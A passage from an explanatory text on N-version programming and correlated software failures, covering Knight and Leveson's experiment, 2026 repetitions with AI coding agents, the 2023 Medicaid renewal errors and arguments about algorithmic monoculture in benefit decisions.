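Officials who can override a program give an agency a second reading of a case. Engineers who build aircraft controls and railway signals have tried to get a second reading from software instead, by asking several teams to write the same program separately and hoping the teams will make different mistakes.

### Three programs and a vote

In N-version programming, N teams write programs from the same specification without consulting each other. A computer runs all the programs, called versions, on the same input, and another program passes on the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware. An aircraft may carry three copies of a part because parts wear out at different times, so two will usually still work when one breaks. Software doesn't wear out, and every copy of a program contains the same mistakes, so programs must be written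 separately to have any chance of containing different ones.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes the use of separately written programs in railway signalling, nuclear reactors and Airbus flight controls. The Airbus system pairs two different computers. If they disagree by more than a set amount, the pair is shut down and another takes over. A benefit office could similarly send a claim to a caseworker whenever its programs disagree.

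The promise of the method depends on how often the versions fail together. Suppose each of three programs gets a claim wrong with probability p, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one program is wrong says nothing about the others. The chance that at least two are wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³.

If three programs each get 1% of claims wrong and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them gets about 0.03% wrong. An office that decides 100,000 claims would then make about 30 mistakes instead of 1,000. If the three programs always fail on the same claims, the office still makes 1,000 mistakes, despite paying for three programs.

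At the reliability that aircraft need, the difference is much larger. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate that if each program fails once in a million runs, three programs that fail independently would together fail about three times in a trillion. Some advocates hoped voting would also reduce the need to test each program carefully. Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, one of the method's leading proponents, suggested that combining versions that had not gone through the usual checks might cut costs and raise reliability.

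### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes, check fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. Because an earlier experiment had used the same problem, Knight and Leveson could rewrite its specification to remove ambiguities.

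Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each student's program was given a different 200, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 programs on one million random cases and compared their results with those of a "gold" program that had already been through several million tests. Each case produced 241 results, most of them intermediate steps, and a program failed the case if any of its results differed from the gold program's.

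The programs were very reliable, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have been expected to fail together on fewer than 130 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, about a hundred standard deviations above the expected number, so chance cannot explain the difference. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, compared with less than one expected under independence, and eight of the 27 failed together on two cases.

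The students' training does not seem to explain why their programs shared faults. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had found at that stage involved programs from both universities. The student with the most professional experience of this type of software wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One of these concerned whether three points lie on a straight line. Such points form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from an unclear specification.

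A later study, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found that programs could fail on the same special cases even when their programmers had made apparently different errors, sometimes in different parts of the programs. Similarly, for the British claimants who received two salaries in one month, one program might mishandle the pay date and another the allowance, and both would be wrong for the same people.

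*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987), a progress report that includes work with Paul Ammann, maps some of the inputs on which individual programs failed. In the examples shown, the failures filled solid patches in which every input gave a wrong result, and a misread legal rule produces the same pattern.

### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for years. They said the student programmers had worked casually, as part of a class, and that 200 tests were far too few for critical software. They also thought the problem, specified in about six pages, was too small to allow much variety. In their own UCLA experiment, teams of two wrote a flight-control program in six languages from a 64-page specification. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before the programs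 were accepted, only one pair was identical.

Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the 200 tests were only an entry check on programs that the programmers had already tested. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also argued that the flight-control study had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults rather than joint failures, and that its specification was long because it prescribed algorithms, which left the programs little room to differ.

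The reply is convincing on the central point, especially since a NASA study whose team included Kelly reached the same conclusion. According to *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, sixty programmers from four universities wrote the study's twenty versions. Bishop reports that a three-program system in this study still failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single program.

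The critics were more persuasive about how strong the dependence usually is. Bishop describes later experiments in which stricter working methods led to fewer shared faults. In one of them, three programs together failed about one-thirteenth as often as a single program. He also thinks the launch problem may be close to a worst case, because it joins so many conditions with "or".

Benefit rules often contain "or" conditions, which can make unrelated mistakes affect the same applicants. Suppose a supplement goes to anyone who is over 75, disabled, or caring for a child. If a program wrongly classes some people as disabled, the mistake changes the result only for people who qualify on no ground. A woman of 80 would qualify anyway. If another team's program makes an unrelated mistake about caring for a child, that mistake also matters only for people who qualify on no ground. If they are a tenth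 of all applicants, Bishop's formula implies that the two programs will fail together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. "Or" conditions cannot be the whole explanation, because the NASA problem had little of this structure and its programs still failed together.

### Hard cases and the variance of difficulty

Even programmers who work in complete isolation will produce programs whose failures are correlated, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) show in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They imagine an agency picking programmers at random from a large population. Let θ(x) (theta) be the share of that population whose program would fail on input x, which measures how hard the input is.

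One randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Now take two programs whose authors the agency picked separately. On a given input x, both fail with probability θ(x) × θ(x), because the choice of one author has no influence on the choice of the other. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is therefore E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

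E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, θ is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input. Two separately written programs both fail on a random input with probability (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ. If their failures were independent, the probability would be only (E[θ])². The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

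Suppose half of all programmers would misread a provision that affects 1% of claims, and all of them get the other 99% right. Then θ is 0.5 on that 1% of claims and 0 on the rest.

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- Under independence, two programs would both fail with probability 0.005² = 0.000025.
- They actually both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times as often.

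The failures in this example are correlated even though neither program was copied from the other. If one program fails on a claim, that claim must be one of the hard 1%, where the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

Voting among separately written programs can't help much if everyone who misreads the provision misreads it the same way. The panel's answer on the affected claims then depends on how common the misreading is among programmers.

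| Programmers who misread the provision | One program wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% |
| 90% | 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% |

If most programmers get a provision wrong, adding programs makes the result worse, because the majority vote becomes more likely to choose the common mistake. If fewer than half get it wrong, extra programs help, though less overall than the average failure rate suggests. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, the average program fails twice in 10,000 runs and the target is less than one failure in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen with the uneven difficulty Eckhardt and Lee assumed.

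Their result describes the average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair may do much better if its two programmers happened to make mistakes on different inputs, but an agency usually can't tell in advance which pair that will be.

### Teams that find different things hard

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, all the programmers come from one population, so they find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, consider teams that deliberately use different methods. Write θ_A(x) for the difficulty of input x under method A and θ_B(x) for its difficulty under method B. The chance that a program of each kind fails on the same input is

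E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

When the programs are written by two different methods, the covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. If it is negative, the programs fail together less often than independent ones would.

Suppose two tricky provisions each affect a different 1% of claims. Half the teams that use method A misread the first, half the teams that use method B misread the second, and no team makes any other mistake. A randomly chosen program then fails on a random claim with probability 0.005. A method A program and a method B program never fail on the same claim, but two randomly chosen method A programs both fail on an average of 0.25% of claims.

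Littlewood and Miller show only that this is possible in theory. It is difficult to predict which inputs a method will make hard. In programs for a nuclear reactor, Bishop found some pairs of faults that never made both programs fail together, though the engineers had not planned this. When the faults had an effect, one program always output a 1 and the other always a 0, so one of them was right each time.

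### Several programs or one good one

Several programs may still be better than one, even if they fail together more often than independence predicts. The software researcher Les Hatton has argued that several versions can beat one good one, and figures from Knight and Leveson's experiment give this some support. Knight and Leveson's reply puts the average failure rate of a three-program system at 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for a single program. A single program would have had to be about seventeen times as reliable as the average to do as well. If the programs had failed independently, the three-program rate would have been roughly 0.0001%, so voting reduced failures but left the rate far higher than independence predicts.

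Three programs also cost more than one, and a team could spend the extra money on testing a single program. Knight and Leveson knew of only one university experiment, by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson, that compared the two approaches. It found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind joint failures. They suggest, plausibly, that this is because test designers tend to overlook the same things as programmers.

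Bishop calls the choice between one program and several a gamble that depends on the quality of the programs. He assumes pessimistically that all faulty programs contain the same fault. If each program has a 50% chance of being free of faults, three are then no safer than one. If the chance is 90%, using three cuts the risk to about a third, and at 99% to about a thirtieth. Extra versions therefore help most when each one is already good, contrary to the early hope that voting would make up for careless work.

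For systems that must almost never fail, testing can't establish whether separately written programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs were independent, joint failures would be so rare that testers could never expect to see one. Suppose instead that two programs fail together once in ten million hours, or about once in 1,100 years. Testers could run them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and conclude that the programs were independent. The system would then be hundreds of times less reliable than they believed.

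A benefit office doesn't have this difficulty, because its errors are far more common. If two programs are each wrong on one claim in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same claim about once in a million claims. An agency with a year's files could easily check whether it happens more often, but it would need a source of correct answers, as Knight and Leveson had in their gold program.

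### Hard provisions in place of hard inputs

The variance result also applies to legal rules, because some provisions are much easier to misread than others. Nearly every programmer will handle steady weekly wages correctly, but many may make mistakes with wages that cover eight weeks. In the bankruptcy experiment by Escher and colleagues, thirteen of fifteen teams built tools that handled at least one type of debt wrongly. If all the wrong tools had given the same answer, the majority in a panel of three tools would have been wrong about 95% of the time. But the teams had misread the statute in several different ways, so some panels would have had no majority and someone would have had to consult the law.

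The versions in most of these experiments also started from one shared specification, and an error in it reaches every team. In a German experiment with reactor software, 12 of the 104 faults came from the specification. Acceptance tests removed most of the coding mistakes, but 10 of the 18 faults that remained were specification faults. Bishop describes another project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a version of the same reactor program. All the remaining faults came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements, though in five cases only one team had misunderstood.

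Three teams working from one lawyer's specification of the wage rule might catch a coding error, but if the lawyer misread the rule as requiring averaged wages, all three programs would average them. To catch the misreading, each team would have to interpret the statute independently.

Engineers usually deal with ambiguity by letting teams send questions to a coordinator, who sends any correction to every team. This works if the coordinator knows what the customer wants. In law, the coordinator's answer is another interpretation of the provision, and sending it to every team removes the disagreement that might have shown the provision was unclear. A team that asks what "in that week" means should perhaps get no answer until all the programs are finished.

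Majority voting also suits law less well than flight control. An aircraft must act within a fraction of a second, but an agency can hold back a new program until a lawyer has reviewed every provision on which the versions differ, and the minority may turn out to be right. *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) discusses a 2026 repetition of Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI-written programs. The repetition makes extra versions look cheaper than they did in the 1980s.

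Disagreement between programs helps reveal a misreading only when programmers are divided over it. If a share θ of programmers misread a provision in the same way, two programs will differ on it with probability 2θ(1 − θ). That is 50% when half of programmers make the mistake, but only about 4% when 98% do. Even ten programs would then all agree more than 80% of the time. Norway's rule on benefits abroad was probably such a case. Ten teams working from NAV's circulars would all have built in the same error. A team that had seen only the European regulation would have been much more likely to write a program that disagreed.

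## Testing independence again: AI-written programs and state Medicaid systems

Writing three versions of a program used to cost about three times as much as writing one, so few organisations outside fields such as aviation and nuclear power did it. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs from written instructions, have made extra versions cheap. In 2026 two groups of researchers used them to test again whether separately written programs fail independently. A similar test had already happened by accident in the United States, where each state had its own system for applying the same federal rule on health insurance.

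### The launch problem with 48 AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. They gave the original specification of the missile-launch decision to five coding agents, which ran 23 AI models between them. Each model tried to write the program once each in Python, Rust and Pascal, making 69 attempts. As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and four produced programs that gave wrong answers.

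Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program. Two or more programs failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages or by different agents still failed together. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agents and both had failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same cases.

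The researchers also tested majority voting in all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. On average, a single program failed on 387 cases in a million, and a group of three failed on 131. In 11,844 groups, the majority was never wrong.

These results are weaker evidence for voting than they appear. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, so any group of three that includes at least two of them always has a correct majority. These 10,296 groups make up 87% of the groups without failures. Of the other 7,000 groups, 1,548 had no failures in the million cases.

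The fall in the average also depends heavily on one program, which failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 combined. Voting is very good at removing such a program, because the other two programs in its group outvote it. But an agency could also find it with a longer test and discard it.

### A shared mistake about circles

Most of the joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions in the launch decision test whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of the programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that covers them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost on a line and fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake would wrongly report that the points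 do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

The published figures are consistent if 18 of the 48 programs made this mistake and it gave wrong results on the same 419 cases. Any group of three that includes at least two of the 18 would then fail on all 419. There are 5,406 such groups, and their failures alone average 131 per group across all possible groups of three. If so, a single program chosen at random was wrong on those cases 37.5% of the time, and a group of three 31% of the time. Voting therefore did little to correct the shared mistake, and roughly four-fifths of the improvement from 387 to 131 came from outvoting the one very bad program.

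The 200 entry tests were unlikely to catch the mistake. If it affects 419 cases in a million, 200 random tests have only about an 8% chance of including one of them.

Ron and colleagues trace many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Ambiguity explains a smaller fault, where the specification allowed two ways of measuring an angle that give different answers in borderline cases. It explains the circle mistake less convincingly, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer. The programs used a familiar formula that is correct for some triangles and wrong for others, much as averaging wages is correct for people with steady pay but can be wrong for others.

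The AI-written programs failed on about 0.04% of cases on average, compared with 0.07% for the students' programs in 1986. This does not establish that AI systems write more reliable code than people. The Shape of Code points out that later experiments with human programmers also found much lower error rates than Knight and Leveson did. The launch problem has also been public for forty years, so the models may have learned from discussions of it. Ron and colleagues list shared training data as a possible reason for shared faults.

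### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

A single programming problem is a narrow basis for conclusions about software in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests, each with a precise description and one correct behaviour. Twelve AI models wrote solutions in five languages, with three styles of instruction and five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then simulated majority votes among the rest.

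The average reliability of a single program was 0.88. Groups of three reached 0.90 and groups of five 0.91. To judge whether such a gain is large or small, Nogueira and colleagues compare it with what independent failures would have allowed. Their measure, redundancy effectiveness, is

effectiveness = (reliability of the group − average reliability of its members) / (reliability under independence − average reliability of its members).

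A program or group counts as reliable on a problem only if it passes every test. Suppose three programs each fail one test out of twenty, so none is fully correct and their average reliability is zero. If their failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability 1 − (3 × 0.05² − 2 × 0.05³) = 0.99275, and all twenty with probability 0.99275^20, or about 0.86. The maximum gain under independence is therefore 0.86. If only 37% of such groups were fully correct, their effectiveness would be 0.37/0.86, or 0.43.

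Nogueira and colleagues found that figure for groups of three. For groups of five it was 0.44, so adding two programs captured almost no more of the available gain. Five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, and the 0.44 figure implies that independent failures would have raised it to about 0.95.

The absolute figures need some caution because about a third of the programs the researchers kept failed at least one test. That would suggest a reliability for single programs nearer 0.68 than 0.88, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The measure also treats all tests as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard tests make programs fail together even when they were written independently, so a low score does not prove that the models reason alike.

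The comparisons between kinds of groups are more useful for choosing programs. Effectiveness was 0.27 when one model wrote all three programs and 0.44 when the group mixed models. Mixing languages helped less, and changing the instructions hardly helped. The best pair of models reached 0.69 in groups of five. But no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, while the better of its two models scored 0.98 alone.

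The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of what the problem allowed. In a benefit system, the closest equivalents are claimants with unusual circumstances, who would gain the most from a second opinion.

Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 of the faulty programs and found that programs which failed on different tests often contained the same underlying fault. In one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, and most of them came from a single wrong approach.

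Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost. Stronger models in their sample had more distinctive failures, so newer systems may do better. But contest problems, unlike statutes, are short and unambiguous, and they consider such problems a best case for independence.

### The Medicaid renewals of 2023

Each American state runs its own Medicaid programme under federal rules, with its own system for deciding who qualifies. During the pandemic, Congress gave states extra money on condition that they kept everyone enrolled. That condition ended on 31 March 2023, and states had to start checking eligibility again. At the time, Medicaid covered about 86 million people.

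Federal rules require a state to first check the information it already has, such as wage records. If this shows that a person still qualifies, the state must renew that person's coverage without asking for anything. It may send a form only to people whose eligibility it cannot confirm, and it may end the coverage of those who do not return it. The state must apply these steps to each person separately, because members of one family can qualify under different limits. In most states the income limit for adults is at or below 133% of the federal poverty level, while the median limit for children is 255%.

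In a typical state, if two parents and a child have an income of 180% of the poverty level, wage records confirm that the child qualifies for Medicaid and suggest that the parents no longer do. The state should renew the child's coverage and write to the parents. But many states' systems tested the household as a unit. When they could not renew everyone, they sent one form for the whole family and ended the child's coverage too if nobody returned it. Parents who knew they earned too much had little reason to reply.

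The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, was by then following monthly figures from the states and talking regularly to state officials and claimants' advocates. After finding the household error in some states, it wrote to all of them on 30 August 2023. In the letter, CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), it told states to test the logic of their systems and report by 13 September. (CHIP is a related programme for children.)

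CMS first counted 30 states and nearly 500,000 people affected (*Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated*, 2023). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported lower and probably more accurate figures. GAO (2024) found the error in 29 states and estimated that about 420,000 people lost coverage in 28 of them, while the remaining state corrected its system in time. Two states accounted for more than 50,000 people each, and fifteen for fewer than 5,000 each.

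At least one of the early state estimates was therefore probably too high. Nevada's and Pennsylvania's were each above 100,000, according to Axios' *Medicaid coverage will be restored for 500K after state reviews* (2023). New York's was about 70,000, including about 41,000 children, according to PBS's *Medicaid coverage restored to about a half million people*.

CMS also required states to restore coverage from the date it ended, without asking people to prove that they had been eligible. A state that could not quickly tell which household members the error had affected had to reinstate all of them. This probably covered some ineligible parents for a while but restored their children's coverage sooner. According to GAO, the states had reinstated everyone by January 2024. Correcting the systems took longer, and in April some states were still checking each person by hand.

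### Shared vendors or a shared misreading

States often buy these systems from contractors, so one contractor's mistake could have spread to many states. The consultancy Deloitte held contracts for eligibility systems in 25 states, according to KFF Health News, so its systems could account for at most 25 of the 29 affected states. Smaller contractors may also have spread the error among their own clients, and CMS met with contractors while it was getting the systems corrected. Finding out whether contractors spread the error would require a list of which contractors each affected state used.

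State officials' statements suggest that they misread the rule. Illinois told GAO that it had not understood the federal guidance to require a check of each individual, so it had programmed its system to check households. Cindy Beane, who ran West Virginia's programme and led the national association of Medicaid directors, told PBS that "it was never clear that this was against the rule". Officials have an obvious reason to blame an unclear rule, and this evidence comes from only two states. CMS considered the regulation clear because it requires a decision based on information about "the individual". Both explanations may be true, because a contractor that misreads a rule can build the same error into the systems it sells to several states.

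The states were not as separate as the students in 1986, since they shared federal guidance and some shared contractors, but their systems still handled households differently. If 29 states were wrong, about 21 were right, and in those states the child in the example kept her coverage. One national system would have been right or wrong for the whole country.

States also made mistakes that other states did not share. Texas wrongly removed about 100,000 people, partly because its system miscalculated how long coverage lasts after a birth. A defect in California's system kept about 175,000 people enrolled who should have been removed.

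A majority vote among three randomly chosen states' systems would have treated households incorrectly 62% of the time, compared with 58% for a single state. Yet any two states would have disagreed about half the time, so comparing their answers would very likely have revealed the problem years earlier.

### Comparing answers instead of counting votes

Taking a vote among program versions produces one answer and loses the evidence that they disagreed, unless someone records the minority's answers. A benefit agency has time to use that evidence, which an aircraft's control system does not.

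The next table gives the chances for a case affected by one of the two shared mistakes above. It assumes that versions are picked at random, either from 48 programs, 18 of which contain the circle mistake, or from 50 state systems, 29 of which test eligibility by household.

| | Three versions | Five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Circle mistake: the majority is wrong | 31% | 27% |
| Circle mistake: at least one version disagrees | 72% | 91% |
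| Household rule: the majority is wrong | 62% | 65% |
| Household rule: at least one version disagrees | 75% | 93% |

With five versions, a vote still gets the household rule wrong about two times in three, while comparing the versions turns up a disagreement more than nine times in ten. Someone then has to read the law to find out which version is right.

In the invented wage office, a second team could write its own program from the statute. The agency would run both programs on last year's claims and find that they differ on all 1,000 claims with irregular wages. Because these differences all have the same cause, a programmer could group them, and the lawyer would have to answer one question about the words "in that week". Some disagreements, like the ones about angles in borderline cases, would have nothing to do with law, and the programmer could settle them alone.

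Coding agents make a second and third version affordable, and the two studies suggest how an agency should commission them. It should use different models, because giving the same model different instructions adds very little. Like human teams, the models should work from the statute and regulations, not from the agency's own specification. Neither study used legal text, however, so their results can't be used to infer how often AI-written versions of a benefit rule would disagree, or how many of the disagreements would matter.

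Ron and colleagues propose research on using shared faults to find ambiguous specifications automatically. Identifying a shared fault requires a correct program to compare with, and an agency that had one would not need the others. Disagreements between programs are easier to find because they can be found without knowing the correct answer.

Researchers have produced sets of legal programs that could be checked in this way. The 52 speeding programs and the 15 bankruptcy tools contain disagreements of this kind, but those experiments were meant to show how people turn law into code, not to check a system in use. The Dutch inspectors came closer to an official check when they compared the probation service's software with the published formula.

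A federal official could have invented the family in the example and asked each state to run it through its Medicaid system. Instead, CMS told states the correct reading of the rule and then relied largely on them to check themselves. In *State response due today on ex parte noncompliance issue impacting kids coverage* (2023), Georgetown CCF, a university research centre on children's health insurance, urged CMS to do its own checks too. That was good advice, because a state that had misunderstood the rule could honestly report that it complied. A later CMS bulletin again requires every state to assess its own renewal process, and to comply fully by 31 December 2026.

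An invented family would have exposed the household error only because some states had read the rule correctly. If all fifty had tested eligibility by household, the child would have lost her coverage in every state. The official would have seen fifty matching answers and, without rereading the regulation, would have had no reason to doubt them.

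## The dispute over judging everyone by the same algorithm

Most research on shared decision rules concerns private firms that hire or lend. Its central term is algorithmic monoculture, which means that the same algorithm or closely related ones make all or most decisions of one type. Critics argue that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions and shut the same people out everywhere. A benefit office has no competitors and usually no fixed number of places to fill, so some of these arguments fail there and others become stronger.

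### How a better ranking can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a vendor's algorithm, which is more accurate but gives every customer the same list.

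A small example based on one of their models shows what can go wrong. Suppose there are three candidates and only the best one is of any use. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides the probability of a ranking by 2 if a firm ranks them itself, and by 2.2 if the algorithm does. The algorithm then puts the best candidate first 60% of the time, compared with 57% for a firm's own ranking.

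| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 hires the best candidate | Firm 2 hires the best candidate | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Firm 1 only | 46.3% | 43.1% | 10.6% |
| Both firms | 43.8% | 43.8% | 12.4% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and both end up worse off than if neither had. If the shared list ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss her, but with separate lists one firm can still pick her when the other doesn't.

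Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under two conditions there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own lists, that has this effect. The first condition is that when two equally accurate lists rank different candidates first, each list's first candidate is better on average than its second. The second is that a firm choosing second does better if its rival used a less accurate list.

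The loss is usually small. In one example with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire is 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, the total is about 4% lower with the shared algorithm. In one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm has no effect. In some cases, a firm is better off using the same list as its competitor.

The effect also depends on one firm hiring a candidate the other firm then can't hire. Paying one claimant doesn't usually stop an agency from paying the next, so in a benefit office a more accurate program makes fewer errors on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is therefore no reason to prefer caseworkers to a more accurate program.

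### Refusal by every decision-maker

*The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) focuses on the person who is refused. It begins with a manager who interviews only candidates wearing purple shoelaces. Creel and Hellman call this rule arbitrary because it doesn't serve the manager's own aims, but argue that it doesn't wrong the applicants, since he doesn't owe it to them to pursue his own interests well.

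Creel and Hellman think the case is different when many employers use the same arbitrary rule. An algorithm might reject everyone from one college because the few graduates of that college in its training data happened to be poor employees. If most employers use that algorithm, the college's graduates have almost nowhere left to apply. They argue that shutting a person out of a major area of life needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule provides none. Even a rule that serves employers' aims may not justify so much exclusion. Breaking up a dominant vendor may not solve the problem, because rival firms often train their algorithms on the same data.

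Creel and Hellman limit the first part of their argument to fields without set criteria for decisions. They accept that an employer who announces criteria may owe it to applicants to follow them. A benefit statute does set criteria, so an agency wrongs even a single claimant by misreading it. When software repeats the misreading, the agency wrongs many more people, and none of them can turn to another state.

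Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, describe such situations using Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points through which people must pass to reach an opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. A national benefit rule can be a severe bottleneck even if the agency interprets it correctly. Fishkin recommends having several sources of authority, which an independent tribunal partly provides.

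### Measuring repeated failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, propose a measure of how often the same people lose out everywhere. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share one would expect if the failures were unrelated:

H = (share of people failed by every system) / (product of the systems' failure rates).

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.8% of applicants (0.2³) would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 4%, then H, the actual rate divided by the rate expected by chance, is 5. For two systems with the same error rate p and error correlation ρ, H equals 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p. If p is 2% and ρ is 0.01, H is about 1.5, so the number of people whom both systems fail is about 50% higher than it would be by chance.

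Bommasani and colleagues trained sets of models on German credit records and American census data. The models in a set either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from its own sample of the same source. On the credit records, the average error rates were almost identical, but the models with shared records failed the same people more often. This pattern generally held across their datasets, with exceptions. In the census data, H, the rate at which all the models fail together divided by the rate expected if they failed independently, was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that compares only groups could therefore miss a person whom every system fails.

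Results were mixed when the systems shared a ready-made model instead of training data. In tests on photographs of faces, systems built on a shared model had fewer failures in common than systems trained from scratch on a smaller collection.

For a single benefit office, H is always 1, however many people it wrongly refuses, because the observed and expected rates are the same. H becomes useful when several agencies decide about the same person. Dutch agencies, for example, take a citizen's official income from the tax authority. A researcher could compare the number of households that wrongly lose both housing and healthcare allowances with the number expected by chance, to estimate how much the shared income figure concentrates harm on the same families.

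### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan argue that with a fixed number of jobs, a shared algorithm changes only who is left out. They illustrate this with three candidates and two firms, assuming that nothing is known about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With one shared ranking, a given candidate gets no job in two of the six possible rankings. With separate rankings, she gets no job in 12 of the 36 possible pairs, so her chance of being left out is one in three either way.

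Hedden and Raghavan point out that even when firms use separate algorithms, an applicant could rank second on every list and still get no job, if each firm's first choice is a different person. They also doubt that a shared algorithm would exclude the same people year after year, because a decent one would respond to new qualifications and recent work.

They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when results follow directly from one ranking. This is plausible, but only if somebody checks. The Dutch probation service used a single program whose correct formulas were public, yet for about seven years nobody noticed that the program had swapped two of them.

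Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. Each firm may know something about a candidate that the others don't, and one shared ranking may use only part of that knowledge. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms sharing one equally accurate estimate. But firms did best when they shared an algorithm that averaged all the separate estimates.

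They find a related objection about learning perhaps the most compelling. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression on a shared system, it may never consider her again, whereas separate systems are more likely to give her another chance. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups of decision-makers are more likely to discover which of two options is better. But in their hiring simulations, firms that shared a combined algorithm made better hires over time than firms with separate algorithms, and the two groups' pooled records identified the best candidates about equally well.

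They doubt that such a combined algorithm is practical. To reproduce the judgment of many hiring managers, its designer would have to ask each manager about the candidates, which might defeat the purpose of automating. If one firm uses a personality test and another searches social media, collecting both kinds of data may cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. Combining judgments may also add less accuracy than the models assume, because managers share biases about candidates' looks and accents.

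Combining judgments is much easier when the question is what a law means. In the invented wage office, 47 of the 50 officials count wages week by week. If the designer had asked them all how they handle a total for eight weeks, he would have learned that most of them did not average it, and that one answer would have applied to every later claim. An aged care assessor's impression that a client is getting worse is harder to combine with others, because somebody has to record it for each client. Asking officials also fails if they have all learned the same mistake. Most Norwegian caseworkers would have repeated the mistake in NAV's circulars about benefits abroad.

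### Benefits without a fixed number of places

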